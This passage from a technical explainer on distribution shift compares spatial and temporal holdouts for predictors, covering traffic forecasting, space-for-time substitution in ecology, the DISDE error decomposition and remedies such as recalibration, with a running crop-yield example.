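Chronos-2's error rose 19% in Los Angeles because the sensors in that cluster were harder to predict, not because they were in a new place. Chronos-2 had not trained on the other sensors either, unless its pretraining data happened to include them. Three networks that had trained on every sensor had errors 17–18% higher in that cluster than on all the sensors together, and a plain historical average had an error 19% higher.

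In San Diego, by contrast, those same three networks and the historical average all had lower errors at weekends than over the whole test period, so weekends were not harder to predict in general. But Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays and only 2% on Sundays.

To measure the effect of leaving weekends out of training, Bishi and colleagues trained another network, Graph WaveNet, on two datasets of equal size, one with weekends and one without. Its average error on weekends was 15.4 vehicles with the first and 29.3 with the second. Both versions were tested on the same data, so the difference of about 14 vehicles is a fair estimate of how much leaving weekends out increases the error.

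Measured severity did not predict the change in error across the nine comparisons (rank correlation −0.47, p = 0.20). When the researchers measured the loss relative to the historical average, to account for difficulty, the correlation was 0.02. Nine comparisons are too few to rule out a relationship, but the design of the networks gives a reason to expect a weak one.

Chronos-2 subtracts the mean of the recent readings and divides by their standard deviation before it forecasts, then reverses both steps. Its forecast f therefore satisfies

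f(a·x + b) = a·f(x) + b, for any a > 0 and any b.

If every reading falls by 50 vehicles, the Wasserstein distance is 50, but the forecast also falls by 50, so the error stays the same. If the same traffic arrives two hours later, the distance is zero because it ignores the order of the readings, but a forecast based on the usual rush hour will be wrong.

### What decides which costs more

Predicting for a new place adds more error when lasting differences between places are large, and predicting for a new period adds more when one event, such as a hurricane, affects many places at once. In the earlier example based on Yuval and Rosset's model, a new county added 0.64 to the mean squared error and a new year added 0.36.

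Whether time or place adds more error can depend on how far ahead the forecast is. Suppose yields also rise by 0.1 tonnes a year and the predictor does not follow the trend. After h years, the error added by time is 0.36 + (0.1·h)², which exceeds the 0.64 added by place from the sixth year onwards. The ministry might find that place matters more for next year's forecast but that time matters more for a forecast ten years ahead.

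Sudden events can make temporal shift severe even over a short horizon. In *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models of traffic, cycling and other city activity on one year, then tested them on later weeks of that year and on the same dates a year or so afterwards. In the later test, most of the models did worse than a simple multilayer perceptron. Using the same dates controls for season, but four of the six datasets run from 2019 into 2020, so the results combine the effect of a longer horizon with that of the pandemic.

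Using a place's own past records reduces the accuracy a predictor loses over time, but can make the loss in a new place appear larger. MTS-CAR-X could track each county's income because it had that county's past records, which it lacked for a new county. A predictor that never uses local history has less accuracy to lose in a new place, though its errors in the places it was trained on may be larger.

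The distance between training and test locations also matters. Vernier's advantage over the uncorrected weather model shrank when its researchers held out a whole region instead of scattered cells. A spatial test on places near the training data can therefore understate how much a predictor degrades in new places.

The details of the split can change which holdout produces the lower score. On the Canadian fires, the U-Net scored lower in new regions than in a new year. *DailyWildfireCAN* also reports a ten-fold test of the DINOv3 model, in which each fold leaves out one region. The average score was 0.304 in the omitted regions and 0.285 in 2024, so here the new year looks harder. But the 2024 score comes from an ensemble of all ten models and a different set of fires, and the researchers warn against attributing the difference to time alone.

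### Space-for-time substitution

If a spatial holdout could replace a temporal one, a ministry with a single year of yields could learn about the future by comparing places. Ecologists often do this because long records are rare. Their method, called space-for-time substitution, uses differences between warm and cool places to predict how warming will affect one place over time.

The assumption is easiest to see in an equation that separates a place's average temperature from its yearly departures:

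Y(s, t) = α + β_S · T̄(s) + β_T · (T(s, t) − T̄(s)) + noise.

T̄(s) is the average temperature of place s and T(s, t) is its temperature in year t. The slope β_S compares warmer places with cooler ones, and β_T compares warmer years with cooler years in the same place. Space-for-time substitution assumes that the two slopes are equal.

Suppose warmer counties yield 0.3 tonnes more per degree because they happen to have deeper soil, while a warm year reduces yields by 0.5 tonnes per degree everywhere. If every county warms by one degree, substituting space for time predicts a gain of 0.3 tonnes, but yields fall by 0.5 tonnes.

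Perret, Evans and Sax (2023), in *A species' response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response*, found such a reversal in ponderosa pines, which grew faster in warmer places but slower in warmer years. They measured tree rings in 23 populations across the western United States. They estimated both slopes with one statistical model, using growth from 1900 to 1982, before the region began to warm steadily.

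They then predicted growth from 1982 to 2015. The spatial slope predicted faster growth, but growth slowed, as the temporal slope had predicted. At sites that had warmed by more than about half a degree, the spatial predictions tended to correlate negatively with actual growth. Under a high-emissions scenario for 2100, the spatial slope implies growth increases of up to 300%, while the temporal slope implies declines in most populations.

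Perret and colleagues offer two possible reasons for such a mismatch. Each population may have adapted to its own climate, so warming harms all of them. Soil, competition or land management may also vary with temperature, as soil depth does in the maize example.

Other tests have had mixed results. *Divergent Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities of Forest Biomass to Climate* (2026) reports that forest biomass responded about ten times as steeply to climate across places as over time. Neuenkamp and Saiz (2025) summarise a study in which more intensive land use changed biodiversity in the same direction in space and time, but by different amounts. *Decomposing the spatial and temporal effects of climate on bird populations* reports that, for 39 species in the mountains of northern Europe over 23 years, the directions of the spatial and temporal effects differed both within and between species.

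Substituting space for time has also worked. *Phenological responses to temperature are similar across spatial and temporal gradients* (2026) reports this similarity for the timing of seasonal events in Europe, such as flowering. In *Space-for-Time Substitution Works in Everglades Ecological Forecasting Models*, Banet and Trexler (2013) predicted how a small fish, the bluefin killifish, responds when its habitat dries out. Models fitted across places did about as well as models fitted over time, and sometimes better. They worked best within the range of conditions in the original data. Comparing their results with other studies, Banet and Trexler suggest that the method suits well-connected sites that have similar species and respond quickly to the change.

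Much of the disagreement may arise because some systems respond to climate faster than others. Flowering dates can follow this year's temperature, but a forest's biomass also depends on which species have settled there and how its soil has developed, and both change much more slowly. For such slow systems, the temporal slope is probably the better guide over a few decades, but it may also fail over several centuries because yearly fluctuations are too short for new species to move in.

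A spatial holdout cannot detect a mismatch between the slopes. In the maize example, a predictor fitted to average temperature and average yield could predict yields in new counties very well and still get the sign of the warming effect wrong. A temporal holdout over years with little warming could also miss the mismatch. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev likewise expect holding out periods to be more useful when the records span several decades or the climate varies more from year to year. The ministry can estimate both slopes from its own 20 years of records and should rely on the substitution only if the two slopes agree.

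### Do the same predictors do best under both holdouts?

A ministry that only wants to choose between predictors needs their ranking to carry over, even if their errors do not. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs of predictors in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

In the county data of Olayinka and Olayinka, six models have scores for both new counties and the final period. DSP-BART-HS came first in both tests for both outcomes, but the rankings of the other five models had little in common. Across all six, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.07 for income ranks and −0.07 for household income. Several models were nearly tied on income ranks, so chance could have changed their order. The gaps between models were larger for household income, where Rao–Yu came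 second in new counties and fifth in the final year.

The ranking of the inputs also changed with the split in the outage results. For the share of customers without power, the Prithvi embeddings gave the lowest error under the random split, about the same error as the other inputs in new states, and the highest error for new events. Their error was highest for new events even though Prithvi's pretraining data run from 1980 to 2023 and so cover the weather on all the test dates.

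In *FLUXtrapolation*, four models had almost the same hourly errors in new years. XGBoost had slightly higher error than the other three at the 90th percentile, but the lowest error of the four at the hottest new sites. Group DRO, a training method meant to reduce error on the groups where a model does worst, had one of the lowest weekly errors in new years, at 3.5. At the hottest sites its weekly error was 7.3, worse than the 6.6 from predicting a constant.

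The crop-yield results are more consistent. GNN-RNN had a lower error than MMST-ViT in all six tests on new regions and in five of the six matching tests on known regions, though two models are too few to show much about rankings in general. MMST-ViT had the smaller percentage gap in five of the six comparisons, so choosing the model with the smaller gap would usually have meant choosing the one with larger errors.

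On the traffic data, the models ranked in the same order for both groups of sensors in all three datasets. This is weak evidence about how they would rank in new places, because the trained models were fitted on data from every sensor. The ranking changed considerably on weekends in San Diego, with a τ of 0.33. Chronos-2 fell from second to fifth of six models, and the historical average overtook both general-purpose networks.

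Bishi and colleagues chose a forecaster separately for weekdays and weekends, using validation data from each. They selected Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends, which reduced the average weekend error from 26.1 vehicles to 21.6. The ministry can similarly choose one predictor for its own counties using a temporal holdout, and another for the counties across the border using held-out counties in held-out years.

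## Tracing a gap to the inputs or to the relationship being learned

A holdout shows when or where a predictor fails, but not why. If the ministry's prediction error doubles in its held-out counties or years, the cause may be input shift, such as hotter weather, or relationship shift, such as a different hybrid. Giving hot training counties more weight could help with the hotter weather but would not help with the hybrid.

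Both causes are usually present. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes temporal shift as a simultaneous change in inputs, labels and their relationship. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, say that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of the three. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) to estimate how much each contributes to the error.

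### Comparing errors on shared inputs

Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q that of the target data, where the predictor f does worse. The conditional risk is the average loss on records with one particular input x:

R_P(x) = E_P[L(Y, f(X)) | X = x], and R_Q(x) = E_Q[L(Y, f(X)) | X = x].

Averaging R_P over the inputs of P gives Err(f; P), and averaging R_Q over the inputs of Q gives Err(f; Q). To isolate relationship shift, we would keep the inputs fixed and replace R_P with R_Q. But R_P(x) is defined only for inputs that occur under P. For example, if no home county ever reached 31 °C, we have no home error at 31 °C to compare with the error under Q.

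Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a shared input distribution S, with density

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the densities of the inputs under P and Q. It is high where an input is common in both datasets and zero where either dataset lacks it. Going from P to Q by way of S splits the gap into three terms:

| Term | Formula | When it is large |
|---|---|---|
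| Familiar inputs | E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | The shared inputs are harder for the predictor than its usual training inputs |
| Relationship | E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] | The same inputs lead to larger errors in the target data |
| Unfamiliar inputs | E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | The predictor does badly on inputs that are common in the target data but rare or absent in training |

The intermediate averages cancel, so the terms add up to exactly Err(f; Q) − Err(f; P).

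Nobody has records drawn from S, but an analyst can reweight the records from P and Q to resemble it:

1. Pool the inputs from both datasets and train a classifier to tell which dataset each record came from. Let π(x) be its estimated probability that a record with input x is from the target data, and α the share of target records in the pool.
2. Give each record from P the weight π / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)], and each record from Q the weight (1 − π) / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)].
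3. Compute the weighted average loss in each dataset. These averages estimate E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q].
4. Compute the ordinary average losses and take the differences.

A record gets a high weight if it could easily have come from the other dataset. The records from P should be held out of training, because otherwise overfitting would look like shift. The method also needs outcomes from the target data, but fewer than it would take to train a predictor, since they are used only to score one.

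### A worked example

Suppose the ministry's predictor flags counties where the harvest will fail, and the error is the share of wrong flags. Counties are either cool or hot.

| | Share of home records | Share of target records | Home error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 80% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Hot | 20% | 80% | 20% | 40% |

The overall error is 12% in the home region and 36% in the target region. With equally many records from each, the classifier gives a cool record a 0.2 chance of being from the target region and a hot one 0.8. Weighting the home records by these chances makes them half cool and half hot (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8), and weighting the target records by their chances of being from the home region does the same. On this shared mix, the error is 15% with home outcomes and 30% with target outcomes.

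The 24-point gap therefore consists of 15 points from the relationship and 9 from the inputs, of which 3 come from familiar inputs and 6 from unfamiliar ones.

That division depends on the route through S. If the ministry changed all the inputs first and kept the home error rates, the error would rise from 12% to 18%, leaving 18 points for the relationship. If it changed the relationship first, the error would rise to 24%, and each cause would account for 12 points. As with time and place in the crossed holdout, part of the increase is an interaction that belongs to neither cause alone, because the error rises most in the hot counties, which also became more common.

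None of the terms also separates error caused by shift from error that arises because the target data is inherently harder to predict. The ministry still needs a reference predictor trained on target data to do that.

### Predicting employment from census data

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on cases where they knew the cause of the performance gap. Using 2018 census data from West Virginia, they trained a model to predict whether a person has a job, deliberately leaving out education, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. In two other tests, they oversampled people aged 25 or under, then applied the model to the general population.

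| Training data | Target data | Familiar inputs | Relationship | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people up to 25 | General population | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people up to 25 | General population | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The figures are percentage points of lost accuracy. In Maryland the relationship term was by far the largest, with a standard error of about one point. When the researchers added education as an input and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Some of that gain may have come from education being useful everywhere.

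When the training data contained nobody over 25, nearly all of the loss came from unfamiliar inputs. The relationship term was about zero, but it applies only to people up to 25 because there was nobody older to compare. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When older people were present but underrepresented, reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. A simpler reason to expect reweighting to work is that the training data included some older people to reweight. Cai and colleagues instead point to the larger familiar-inputs term, but most of the loss still came from unfamiliar inputs.

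### The satellite images again

Cai and colleagues also used DISDE to study why DANN, a method designed for distribution shift, failed on FMoW-WILDS, the land-use images from before 2013 and from 2016 onwards. DANN uses unlabelled later images to learn internal features whose distribution looks the same in both periods. They replaced X in the decomposition with the features from each network's second-to-last layer.

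| Training method | Familiar features | Relationship | Unfamiliar features | Total loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

DANN removed most of the loss from changed features, but the relationship between features and labels became less stable, so the total loss hardly changed. This could happen if, for example, airports were more common in the later images. The earlier and later features could then have the same overall distribution only if some airports had features resembling those of other categories.

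Both networks classified the same images with the same labels, so the kind of shift here depends on the features a network uses, as it did for the yearbook classifier that relied on hair length.

### When the comparison breaks down

If the classifier can always tell the two datasets apart, they share no inputs and the decomposition is undefined. This could happen in the ministry's records simply because a national fertiliser price identifies the year, so no record from 2018 would have a counterpart in 2000–2015. Coordinates identify counties in the same way. The ministry can leave such columns out of the comparison, but any effect they have on the error then counts as relationship shift.

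The result also depends on which inputs the comparison includes. In the soil example, DISDE would attribute the whole rise in mean squared error, from 0.64 to 2.32, to the relationship if the ministry compared only rainfall, but to the inputs if it also compared soil. A large relationship term may therefore mean that maize responds differently across the border, or only that the comparison lacks a variable.

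DISDE works for average losses, but not for F1 or the worst group's score. It also compares only two datasets at a time, so with a crossed holdout the ministry would run it once for each shifted test set, always against the test set of seen counties in seen years.

### Do time and place cause different kinds of shift?

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied DISDE to many pairs of datasets from the US census and from traffic records. The table shows how much XGBoost's accuracy fell and the share of that fall that came from a change in the relationship being learned.

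| Change | Outcome | Fall (points) | Share from relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% |
| California to South Dakota | Income above $50,000 | 9.9 | 65% |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Changed address in the past year | 8.3 | 82% |
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
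| California to Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |

The gap came mostly from relationship shift for every change of place, and mostly from input shift for the change of time. Liu and colleagues suggest that unrecorded economic and political conditions differ between places but stay fairly constant within one state. This may explain why spatial gaps involve more relationship shift, but the table's only temporal case covers one state and one outcome. The relationship can also change over time, since a new maize hybrid or treatment can alter it within a few years.

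The kind of shift also affects how well an analyst can choose between predictors using familiar data. Across 22 methods with many settings each, accuracy in 2010 explained 75% of the variance in accuracy in 2017. For the changes of place, accuracy in the original place explained 4% to 51% of the variance in accuracy in the new place.

Liu and colleagues looked for where the relationship differed most. They fitted one predictor to California and one to Puerto Rico, weighting both datasets towards shared inputs, and identified the people on whom the two disagreed. These were mainly college-educated people in management, business and education. Since such jobs depend on communication, the researchers added English proficiency as an input. The fall in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy in California stayed at about 82%, so the new input hadn't simply improved the predictor everywhere.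 It made no significant difference in South Dakota.

### From kinds of shift to single variables

Liu and colleagues had to guess that language mattered. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the responsible variables statistically. Their method first splits the gap into three parts: changes in baseline variables such as age, changes in the other inputs for people with the same baseline, and changes in the outcome for people with the same inputs. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the second and third parts among individual variables. For this calculation, it scores each set of variables by the share of the variation in performance changes between groups that a shift in those variables alone could explain.

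In one test, the accuracy of a neural network that predicts whether a person has public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. Most of the fall came from relationship shift, and income contributed far more to it than any other ranked variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may explain this, since the same income buys more in some states than in others.

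*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether any sizeable subgroup suffers an unacceptable loss, because an average can hide a group that does much worse. The user decides in advance what counts as sizeable and unacceptable. With another network for the same two states, accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, but by 19.4 in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data. A shift in demographic variables could explain these losses. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result about income, because Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as baseline variables and did not rank them.

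Singh and colleagues then retrained the network only for the affected subgroup, using the demographic variables. The AUC in Louisiana rose from 0.692 to 0.748. Retraining for everyone gave 0.730, though the two confidence intervals overlap.

In their other case, a predictor of hospital readmission lost 6.1 points of accuracy between an academic hospital and a safety-net hospital, which serves mainly patients with little money or insurance. The tests identified the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for both input and relationship shift. The researchers checked how this number was derived from each hospital's data and found that the definitions differed, which retraining would not have revealed. After they corrected the mismatch, the test for subgroup losses from input shift was no longer significant.

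More recent work uses the same distinction to evaluate and monitor models. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, used Liu and colleagues' datasets to test a network pretrained on artificial tables. They recommend it when only the inputs shift, but found that it degrades substantially when the relationship changes. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) proposes a stepwise check for credit scores that have got worse at separating defaulters from other borrowers. It tests whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the decline, then whether input shift does, and attributes the rest to the model. That remainder would also include the effect of any variable the lender never recorded, so it is weak evidence that borrowers' behaviour has changed.

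### Heart failure in 90 hospitals

An analyst can also study changes in the relationship without holding out any data. *Validation of prediction models* (Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2017) examines a model that uses 11 variables, such as age and blood pressure, to predict death within a year of admission for heart failure. The data covered 14,857 patients from 90 hospitals in Ontario, about half from 1999–2001 and half from 2004–2005.

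They fitted a series of random-effects logistic regressions, which treat the hospitals' departures from the average as draws from a normal distribution. In simplified form,

log-odds of death = a + u_h + γ · (second period) + (b + v_h) · score,

where the score combines the 11 variables, u_h is hospital h's departure in baseline risk, γ is the change over time, and v_h is the hospital's departure in how strongly the score predicts death.

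Baseline risk varied with place and time. For the same reference patient, the risk of death ranged from about 17% to 29% in 95% of hospitals. The odds of death were 11% lower in the second period, which would reduce a risk of 22% to about 20%. The raw death rate fell only from 32.5% to 31.5%, probably because the later patients had slightly worse scores. Input shift and relationship shift can therefore partly cancel out, so a small gap does not prove that little has changed.

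The effect of the score barely changed over time. Among the 11 separate variables, only the effect of cirrhosis differed between periods, and one such result among 11 tests could easily be chance. The evidence is less clear for differences between hospitals. Austin and colleagues call the variation minimal, but they estimate that the effect of the score ranged from 0.76 to 1.26 in 95% of hospitals, where 1 is typical. The test for this variation was borderline (p = 0.048).

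Unlike a holdout, this approach uses every patient to fit the final model. It also separates a change in baseline risk from a change in how the predictors relate to the outcome, which a single error on held-out patients would combine. But it assumes that the logistic equation is right and that a new hospital resembles the 90 in Ontario. Two periods give only one difference over time, which is no basis for predicting a third period. The regressions also don't measure the overall error on new patients, so a hospital would still need a holdout for that.

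Austin and colleagues also tested whether the effect of time varied between hospitals, which is an interaction between time and hospital on the log-odds scale. They found no significant variation (p = 0.10) but warn that the test may have had little power.

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are too high or too low, but the predictors' effects are stable | Recalibration | A modest number of recent or local outcomes |
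| Hard but familiar inputs have become more common | Reweighting the training data | Inputs from the target, but no outcomes |
| The target has inputs that training lacked | New labels for those inputs | Outcomes for the missing kinds of record |
| The relationship differs because of an unmeasured variable | A new input | The variable in both the training and the target data |
| The relationship differs for unknown reasons | New labels from the target | Enough outcomes to retrain, ideally from where the relationship differs most |
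| One variable appears to cause both kinds of shift | Checking how each place or period records it | Access to the original data |

Recalibration changes the level of the predictions without changing the predictors' effects. In the heart-failure model, it would lower every patient's log-odds by the same amount in the second period. EuroSCORE is another natural candidate for recalibration, because it still ranked heart-surgery patients well even as its predicted risks became far too high.

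Recalibration would also remove most of the error in the soil example. Subtracting the average error of 1.4 tonnes from each prediction across the border would reduce the RMSE from 1.5 to 0.6, the same as that of a predictor fitted there to rainfall alone. Yield surveys in 15 randomly chosen counties would estimate the correction with a standard error of about 0.15 tonnes.

Reweighting takes little effort, but it helps only when fitting common inputs has made a predictor fit rare ones worse, and giving the rare ones more weight would improve their fit. If the predictor already fits both, reweighting doesn't improve it, and the extra weight on a few records makes its estimates noisier.

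Liu and colleagues added 250 people from Puerto Rico to the California training data. Accuracy improved more when they chose these people from the group where the relationship between inputs and outcome differed most from California's than when they chose them at random.

A change in base rates is worth checking for before retraining. Across 15 prediction tasks and 19 methods, Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy on data from the training distribution and the change in the label distribution together explained 99% of the variance in accuracy under shift. DISDE can test for label shift if the analyst uses Y in place of X, although accuracy can also change because an easier-to-predict class has become more common.

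The ministry can run these diagnoses on its 40 held-out counties, where it knows the yields. It has no yields from across the border, so there it can only train the classifier that compares inputs. The classifier would identify foreign counties unlike any at home, which are good places for the first yield surveys, but it can't show whether the relationship between inputs and yields is different there.
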